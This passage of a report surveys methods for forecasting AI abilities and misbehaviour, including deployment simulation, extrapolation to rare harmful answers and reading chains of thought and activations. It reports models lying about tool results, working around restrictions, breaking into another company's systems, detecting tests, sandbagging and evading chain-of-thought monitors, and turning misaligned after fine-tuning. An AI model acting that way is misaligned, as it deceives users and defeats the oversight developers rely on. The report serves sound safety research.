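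To count false alarms, Howe used 15 runs in which the model could not develop the ability. In ten, the language contained no repetition, so induction would not have helped the model, and in the other five, the model had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. But a previous-token head would not have helped in a language without repetition either, so those ten runs were an easy test.

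Howe then designed a harder test, using a language in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next for a reason other than induction. Previous-token heads now formed even where induction could not. The alarm, which had looked reliable in the earlier results, went off in all 10 runs in which induction was blocked.

Howe then required a second sign at the same check, a slight improvement in predicting repeated text. The combined alarm produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the ability arrived, it gave a median lead of 1,900 steps and got the order exactly right. Howe had written down the combined rule before the test, which makes it more convincing than a fix found afterwards.

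The combined alarm never went off in the study's 33 blocked runs, but at 95% confidence this is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 9%. If a developer watches for 200 abilities during a training run and 10 of them arrive, a 9% rate would produce about 17 false alarms alongside at most 10 correct ones. Staff who have to stop an expensive run for each alarm may soon start to ignore them.

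### What a developer of large models would need

Howe's study is a single-author preprint, with no sign of peer review so far. Howe registered the predictions in his or her own public repository rather than with an independent body. The models were trained on a single gaming graphics card, and the code and data are public, so other researchers could repeat the work cheaply. The study covers one harmless ability, and researchers had described its precursor years earlier.

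In models that other people trained, five from the Pythia family and two generations of the Allen Institute's OLMo, the previous-token head came before the ability. This is some evidence for the order of events but shows little about the timing, because the developers published only occasional saved versions. After 1 billion tokens of training, OLMo-2 had the previous-token head but not the ability, and the next version Howe could check had been trained on 21 billion.

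A developer who wanted to use such signs for a dangerous ability would first have to find its precursor, and nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that people worry about. Researchers would have to discover how models perform the task, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition, but in networks many thousands of times larger than theirs. The developer would also need a collection of blocked runs, including some designed to fool the alarm. Howe thinks such runs are the most useful thing to copy. Developers could produce them with small models, but nobody knows whether an alarm tuned on small models would work on a large one.

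A warning sign can also fail when the training method changes. In Howe's experiments on grokking, the alarm that raised the fewest false alarms under normal training gave almost no warning once the method changed. Developers of the largest models change their methods constantly and train each model once, so they can't first measure the usual gap between the alarm and the gain over 30 runs.

Even a perfect alarm would give only a short warning. If the 84% figure held for a large model, which nobody has tested, the alarm would go off on about day 51 for an ability that arrived on day 60 of training. Nine days is enough time to pause the run, restrict who can use the model and prepare tests for it, but far too little for hospitals to replace vulnerable software or for a parliament to pass a law. Those preparations need the earlier but vaguer warnings that come from scaling laws and trends.

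### Abilities that nobody has named

All of these methods require someone to say in advance what to look for. To count rare successes, a tester needs a task and a way to recognise success. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task. Researchers can find a precursor only if they know which ability it leads to, and they can create blocked runs only if they know what to remove from the training data.

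On the grokking runs, Howe tested a possible general sign that something new is forming, a measure of the network's internal state that did not use the right answers to the task. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a retest Howe had planned beforehand, it gave warnings in runs where the model never generalised, and it turned out to respond mostly to changes Howe had made to the training.

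Regular tests during training don't reliably warn of an abrupt gain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, points out that if a little more training can produce a new ability, a clean result halfway through offers limited assurance about the finished model. The tests also cover only the abilities that someone has thought to list.

A gain that nobody forecast won't appear in the forecasters' record unless somebody goes looking for it. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) calls failing to forecast a technology that does appear just as serious as predicting one that doesn't, but leaves measuring such failures to future work. Induction heads would have been such a failure. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and nobody described an induction head until 2021. A developer in 2018 could have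 measured previous-token heads at every step of training without any reason to think they were a sign that induction heads were coming.

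## Predicting how a model will behave after release

A developer can test what a trained model is able to do, but ordinary safety tests are poor at predicting its propensities, meaning how it will tend to behave when millions of people use it. Testers usually write or pick prompts that are likely to provoke misbehaviour, so their results don't show how often the model will misbehave in everyday use. To forecast that, a developer needs a realistic sample of what people will ask the model. Even the largest sample a developer could afford would be too small to forecast the rarest failures.

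### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, a five-step method that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has started to use before releasing a large language model (LLM).

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
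2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. The researchers run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. They add any new kinds to their list, freeze the instructions for marking replies, and record how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, they mark a sample of real replies using the same instructions and compare the rates.

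For example, GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that people had had with GPT-5.2. About 25 in 100,000 replies contained hateful content, so the forecast was that GPT-5.4 would produce hateful content at the same rate after release.

The method assumes that people will have much the same conversations with the new model as they had with the old one. It also simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can miss problems that build up over several turns. The researchers simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not improve their estimates much.

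The researchers tested the method on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

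### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer first wants to know whether each problem will get better or worse. The researchers compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's existing tests, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These adversarial prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the adversarial prompts 54%.

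Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Three of the adversarial test's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed the test, so it could not show a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation leads by only 9 to 7 out of 10. When we also count the smaller changes, it leads by 20 to 16 out of 27.

The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that, and some were much worse.

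| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what its tools found | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using web search as a calculator | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simplest forecast is that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would be more accurate than this forecast, but their results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error was no lower. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.

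Three behaviours account for most of that result, because the scoring rule gives more weight to large errors on common behaviours. The simulation did very well on lying about tools, but a similarly poor result on false facts roughly cancelled this out, and it also did badly on the misuse of web search. Many of the other rates hardly changed between the two models, so a prediction of "no change" was hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that prediction for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Developers care most about the large changes, so the simulation may still be worth running, but nobody can tell beforehand which behaviours will change.

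The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered a revised set, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published accuracy figures come from the revised set. The first set beat neither the no-change assumption nor the adversarial prompts by a statistically significant margin. In the final analysis, the advantage over the adversarial prompts is just significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers had by then corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures after seeing the outcomes, and they do not present this result as confirmation.

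### The largest error

OpenAI calls the last behaviour in the table "calculator hacking". The model uses its web browser tool to do a sum, then behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The problem had tripled, but anyone who relied on the forecast would have thought it had nearly gone away.

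To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to its own users' conversations and compared the new replies with the originals. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation. They then compared these simulated replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users to isolate the effect of a change in what people ask. Such changes never produced an error larger than a factor of about 2.5. The biggest errors came from the simulation, and the researchers suspect the main reason was that they generated the replies with software different from that used to serve real users. They have since fixed this, but the GPT-5.4 figures date from before the fix.

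This is fairly good news for the method, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will want. But the conversations also change. While a single model was in use, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

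Calculator hacking is also the only evidence so far that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit later detected it in a simulated release of that model. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They calculate that this rules out new kinds of misbehaviour that occur more often than about 3 times in 100,000, assuming the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

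### A developer marking its own work

OpenAI invented this method, tested it on its own models with private data, and decided which behaviours to count. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, marked all the replies, both in the simulation and in real use. If it misses some subtle kind of deception, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will look accurate. So the comparison shows that the simulation predicts what GPT-5 Thinking will find in real use, which matches actual misbehaviour only if GPT-5 Thinking marks well. To detect some kinds of dishonesty, it needs to read the model's chain of thought, which is becoming harder to monitor in newer models.

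The sample also contains only ChatGPT conversations whose users let OpenAI use their data. It excludes business accounts, chats with attached files and "temporary" chats, which someone who wants help with a crime may well prefer.

OpenAI has used the method for later models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more often than its predecessors in simulations. It was too persistent, worked around restrictions and sometimes lied to users. OpenAI described the absolute number of cases as low. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found about half as many serious problems as with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Outsiders can judge such forecasts only if OpenAI also publishes how often the problems occur in real use.

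### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

If a model behaves well only during tests, any forecast based on those tests will be too optimistic. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a mix of transcripts and asked it which came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Some of the real conversations did look like tests, because the users were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

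A model that can spot a test may not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for remarks that someone was testing its conduct. They found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations and in between 1.2% and 26.8% of traditional tests of conduct. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

However, GPT-5.2 was replying here to conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2 itself. In an actual forecast, a different model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that they don't sound like its own. Newer models are also more likely to detect tests. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentions being tested far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found its tests of Astra less informative as a result. OpenAI now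 monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, so the company isn't relying on forecasts alone.

### Simulating the tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because they also respond to what their tools return. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over the internet hundreds of times in one task. Nobody can restore every outside system to its state at the time of the original task. The developer also can't safely connect the new model to live systems, because the model might do the damage that the developer is trying to forecast.

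Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response. To test its realism, the researchers showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. When the simulator had no extra resources, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

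This experiment used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. When GPT-5.4 repeated tasks that GPT-5.4 had done before, it misbehaved at about the same rates. That is encouraging, but it is the easiest case, because the simulator can copy from the original record as long as the agent does roughly what the earlier agent did. A more capable model may try something new, and then the simulator has to predict the result without a record to copy. The record contains nothing close to an agent breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face this year.

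Tool errors can also reveal to a model that it is in a simulation. According to a reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to say they are being tested when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly. This seems to happen in real use too, so such a remark does not prove that the simulation looks fake.

### A version that outsiders can run

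Independent researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

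Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models. The WildChat forecasts predicted calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although none of the original conversations could have contained it. For behaviours that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works on long tasks, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. This isn't surprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

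Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the marker, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for one of them, hiding uncertainty, roughly tripled. An outside auditor could therefore use public chats to rank a chatbot's common faults, but should not trust them for agents.

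### Failures too rare to show up in a sample

Even a realistic simulation can miss rare failures. If a model fails disastrously once in every 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure. For a 95% chance, the developer would have to simulate about 30 million conversations and have a model mark every reply.

If a model passes a set of tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of tests, at 95% confidence. A model that never lies in a hundred tests could therefore still lie in about 3% of cases, and one that never fails in a million conversations could still fail about 3 times per million. At that rate, a service that answers a billion messages a day would produce about 3,000 failures a day.

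OpenAI accepts that its simulation can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. This hardly matters for rude replies, but a single useful answer about making a nerve agent may be enough to cause serious harm if it reaches the wrong person. The average therefore matters less for such instructions than the tail risk, which is the risk from behaviour too rare to be likely to appear in testing.

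Testers can find more serious failures in the same number of conversations by replaying the kinds most likely to produce them. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is about dangerous chemicals, and that nearly all the serious failures happen in those. A tester who replays only chemical conversations will see about 1,000 times as many failures, and can divide the failure rate by 1,000 to estimate the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest doing something like this in future. It works only if the tester knows which kinds of conversation produce the failures, and a test designed to produce many severe failures can itself be dangerous.

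### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query that the model refuses in a test may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure a query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it gets a harmful answer from the model. One can estimate p by asking the same question many times, or calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities.

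The method converts each p into a score that spreads out the very small probabilities:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. Jones and colleagues then look at what share S of the queries score above any given level. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

ln S = aψ + b

They fit a and b (a is negative) to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n queries should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ. Converted back into a probability, the forecast for the riskiest query is

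p(n) = e^(−K/n^s), with s = −1/a and K = e^(b/a)

Hu and colleagues used the same kind of formula to predict rare successes from a model's size, with the number of parameters where this one has the number of queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. In this theory, the extremes of very different quantities tend to follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and offer some intuition for this choice but no proof.

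Suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries. The riskiest gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the tenth riskiest once in a million. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can draw the line through these two points alone. −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 for the one-in-100 query to 9.2 for the one-in-1,000 query. Each further tenfold increase in the number of queries should cut it by another third.

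| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

An ordinary test that asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly find no failures. Yet according to the forecast, one of a billion users will find a query that produces a failure nearly half the time. The forecast is very sensitive to the data. If the riskiest tested query had produced a failure once in 30,000 tries instead of once in 10,000, the forecast failure rate for a billion queries would be 17%.

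Small risks add up over many queries, as they do over many attempts at one task. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

### How well the extrapolation worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each, meant to get information from Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers used a test of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. In 72% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. That share rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000.

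Getting within a factor of ten is a loose standard, and the forecasts that missed it could be very far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been off by a factor of thousands for the average to be that high. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors came to less than 0.02 in absolute terms. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, and for safety underestimating is worse than overestimating.

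Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, such as a statement of which two household products make chlorine gas. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or step. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would elicit that ingredient or step more than half the time.

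They also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. They varied the standing instructions that tell a model what its job is, and asked it multiple-choice questions about what it would do. In the cases that matter most, where none of the tested instructions had made the model choose the bad option, the predicted probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does in real use.

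Forecasts for billions of uses remain untested. Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They call this only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, which seems optimistic because small errors in the slope grow quickly. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers learn from each refusal and think up new kinds of query.

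### Training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* why these forecasts go wrong. The forecasts vary by chance, because the ten highest scores would be different in another sample. This noise follows the same pattern for every model, apart from its scale, and usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The tail may also bend away from a straight line, and if the scores rise faster than the line among very rare queries, the forecast will be too low.

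The most dangerous errors come from rare kinds of query that the test doesn't contain. Suppose one prompt in 100 million reliably gets past a model's safeguards. A test of a million prompts will probably include none of these, but 10 billion uses will include about 100. If the model's responses to ordinary prompts are a poor guide to its responses to these rare ones, no method of extrapolating from ordinary prompts will help.

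Forecasts can be too low for real prompts too. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

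They therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small group, which represents the test, and a large group, which represents real use. They use the small group to forecast the worst results in the large group, and take the squared error of the forecast as the loss. Gradient descent then changes the model so that its riskiest results fall closer to the line.

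A model can become more predictable by behaving worse. In one experiment, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) contained a password that the model was never to reveal. Training the model only to reduce the forecast error made the forecasts much more accurate, but raised the highest chance of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by letting a prompt influence the training only when doing so would lower that prompt's risk.

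With this safeguard, training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, making the error itself about 8 times smaller. Training the model only to avoid leaks cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training reduced the worst leaks about equally, so the new method's advantage here was that people could tell from a small test how bad the worst case would be. In a second setting, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for reward cut it by a factor of 15. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts.

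Training a model to lower a risk score can make the score less reliable. The score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model for leaks. The model leaked the password in 388 replies before this training and in none after it.

None of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. The training also needs examples of the rare, dangerous kinds of prompt, which must sometimes fall into the large group but not the small one. The trained models did well on new passwords and grids, but only against the kinds of danger included in their training. A developer could use this method to make known attacks easier to forecast, but an attack nobody has thought of might still lie far above the line.

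### Testing the forecaster

All of these forecasts come from people who tested their own methods. In April 2024 the research organisation GovAI published Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, which proposes testing how well developers can predict their own models' behaviour. Chan calls this a prediction evaluation. His main example is an imagined regulator that has to approve risky models before release.

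The developer submits its model and the results of its own tests. The regulator then writes new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. If the developer's tests were about certain chemical weapons, for instance, the new ones might cover others. The regulator describes the new tests to the developer but makes sure the developer can't run them. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares these predictions with the real results.

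A developer whose predictions are little better than a coin toss probably doesn't know how far to trust its own test results. The regulator could then require more tests or closer monitoring, or block the release until the predictions improve.

Beating a coin toss can be too easy, however. If the model fails nine tests out of ten, a developer that always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time. Chan suggests comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. The no-change assumption is a similar baseline for deployment simulation, and the simulation's failure to beat it shows how demanding such a comparison can be.

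Underestimating a dangerous ability does more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator scoring developers' predictions might penalise underestimates more heavily. Developers could then protect themselves by always predicting the worst. Chan proposes that regulators also judge the reasoning behind each prediction, or look for developers that repeatedly overestimate.

Chan isn't sure the exercise would be worth the trouble. A regulator that doubts a developer's tests could run more tests instead of asking anyone to predict the results. And if nobody can predict such results well, there is little point in scoring each developer separately.

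Deployment simulation follows Chan's proposal, which Williams and colleagues cite, in making forecasts that someone can later score. Chan would have the regulator choose the questions and score the answers, which would remove the conflict of interest. But the regulator would compare the forecasts with further tests, whereas OpenAI compares them with real use. If a model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, its developer could predict every test result correctly and still be wrong about how the model will behave after release.

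## Predicting behaviour from a model's reasoning and internal workings

A record of good behaviour supports forecasts only for situations like those it covers. Suppose two models have each refused a thousand requests to help with fraud. One has learned to refuse anything that would defraud someone, and the other to refuse requests that contain certain phrases. Their records are identical, but only the first will refuse a fraudulent request that avoids those phrases. Anyone who knew why each model refuses could predict this without testing them.

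Researchers try to predict a model's behaviour from the text it writes before it answers, from patterns that another program can find in that text, and from the network's internal workings. The argument that nobody can prepare depends on such predictions being impossible.

### A behaviour that nobody foresaw

In 2025 Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The examples contained no indication that the code was insecure. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to people who were bored. Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The team named it emergent misalignment. Misalignment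 means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

The fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Training on the same insecure code had no such effect when the user in each example asked for it for teaching purposes. The bad code alone therefore did not cause the change, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

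Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various results would be, and they rated the actual results as highly surprising. This is weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because the team didn't ask for probabilities that could be scored. People may also find a shocking result more surprising than an equally unlikely dull one. Still, nothing in the survey suggests that the field expected these results, and the team didn't expect them either.

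### What a model writes before it answers

A model's written reasoning can reveal a change that affects more than the current task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out a chain of thought, for giving wrong advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance. In its chain of thought, the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT, but the retrained models sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Someone who read this in the model's reasoning about a car question would have had some reason to expect misbehaviour on other subjects.

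However, the chain of thought often leaves out what determined the answer. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the prompt that changed the model's answer, but the chain of thought didn't mention it. In other experiments, researchers altered the chain of thought partway through and the answer often stayed the same, so the model can't have depended much on the steps it had written. More capable models are not reliably better in this respect.

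An admission in the chain of thought is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks and its chain of thought reveals the cheating in 80% of those cases. If the monitor finds nothing suspicious on a task, the chance that the model cheated falls from 1% to 0.2%. If the chain of thought reveals only 20% of the cheating, the chance falls only to 0.8%.

Monitorability is the extent to which someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. It fell in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over the content of its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors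 noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks too. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Most of these results concern capability, since the testers had told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and suspects that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if those tests depend on reading the chain of thought, a less revealing chain of thought would improve Astra's score even if its behaviour were no better.

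Later models' reasoning may be even harder to read. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies may take the technique further until nobody can follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

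### Training a program to read the reasoning

A chain of thought may contain useful information even if what it says is misleading, just as a doctor can learn something from a patient's slurred speech without believing the patient's words. Levy and colleagues therefore trained programs, which they call Behavior Forecasters, to predict a model's future behaviour from the prompt, chain of thought and answer of a single run.

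They forecast two things. The first was rerun consistency, the chance that the model will give the same answer if asked again. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, so if six of the other nine runs matched the first run's answer, the correct forecast for that run was 0.67. The second was counterfactual sensitivity, which is how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. If the model always gives a certain answer, but only 40% of the time after the researchers delete a sentence, that sentence scores 0.6.

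Each forecaster started as a copy of the model it was to predict, and the researchers then trained it on many runs with known outcomes. They compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs as ordinary text, and with simple signals taken from the model's final answer, such as the probability the model gave it. These are the rank correlations with the true values for Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model:

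| Predictor | Will the answer repeat? | Which parts of the prompt matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Signal from the final answer | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The trained forecaster did much better and, by the researchers' estimate, used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power of the two large models. It is less clear that the chain of thought was responsible. On a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, removing the chain of thought from the forecaster's input lowered the correlation for repeated answers from 0.57 to 0.32, but for the parts of the prompt only from 0.723 to 0.714. Levy and colleagues write that the loss hurts both tasks substantially, but the like-for-like comparison supports this only for repeated answers. For the parts of the prompt, the forecaster seems to have learned mostly from prompts and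 answers.

The forecasters also did badly on unfamiliar kinds of question. The researchers trained them on two of three datasets (word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles) and tested them on the third. From highest to lowest, the correlations for repeated answers were 0.24, 0.12 and practically zero. Further training on the new dataset raised all three, but only to 0.19 for word problems.

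These forecasts are currently of limited use to a planner. A hospital could use them to identify answers that a chatbot wouldn't repeat, and have a doctor check those. But the forecasts cover only how small models answer harmless questions when given the same prompt again, or the same prompt with a piece missing. Training a forecaster for a new behaviour also requires running the model until the behaviour has occurred many times.

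### Directions inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. One can think of such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2025 researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions in this space that correspond to character traits such as flattery or malice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The model answers questions both with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

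v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also monitor how far a model's activations lie along v.

To forecast the effect of training, a developer can measure the training data in the same way before using it. If the answers in the data lie further along the flattery vector than the answers the model would have given, training on them should make the model more likely to flatter. The developer doesn't need to find any flattering sentences in the data, which matters because *From Data to Behavior* (2026), which also uses activations to predict the effects of training data, claims that neither human readers nor leading models can reliably spot the harmful signals by reading.

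The directions seem fairly stable during training, and such forecasts would be of little use otherwise. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that vectors extracted early in a model's main training run still steer the finished model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict how badly a fine-tuned model would do on particular questions from the activations those questions produced before the fine-tuning.

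Wang and colleagues used a related method to explain emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, and obtained 2.1 million features from GPT-4o. They ranked these by how much more active they became after training on bad advice, and took the top 1,000. They then turned each one up in the original model and down in the misaligned ones to see which changed the behaviour, and ten stood out. Turning up the most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona", could make the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down could make the misaligned versions behave better.

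Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters, including villains, from the text in its main training run. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice then strengthens one of the villains, and the model answers questions on every subject in that character. This would also explain why examples in which the user asked for insecure code did not cause misalignment, since a helpful teacher would write such code too. The toxic persona feature sometimes showed that training was causing misalignment before the model's answers did, so the researchers propose using such features as an early warning.

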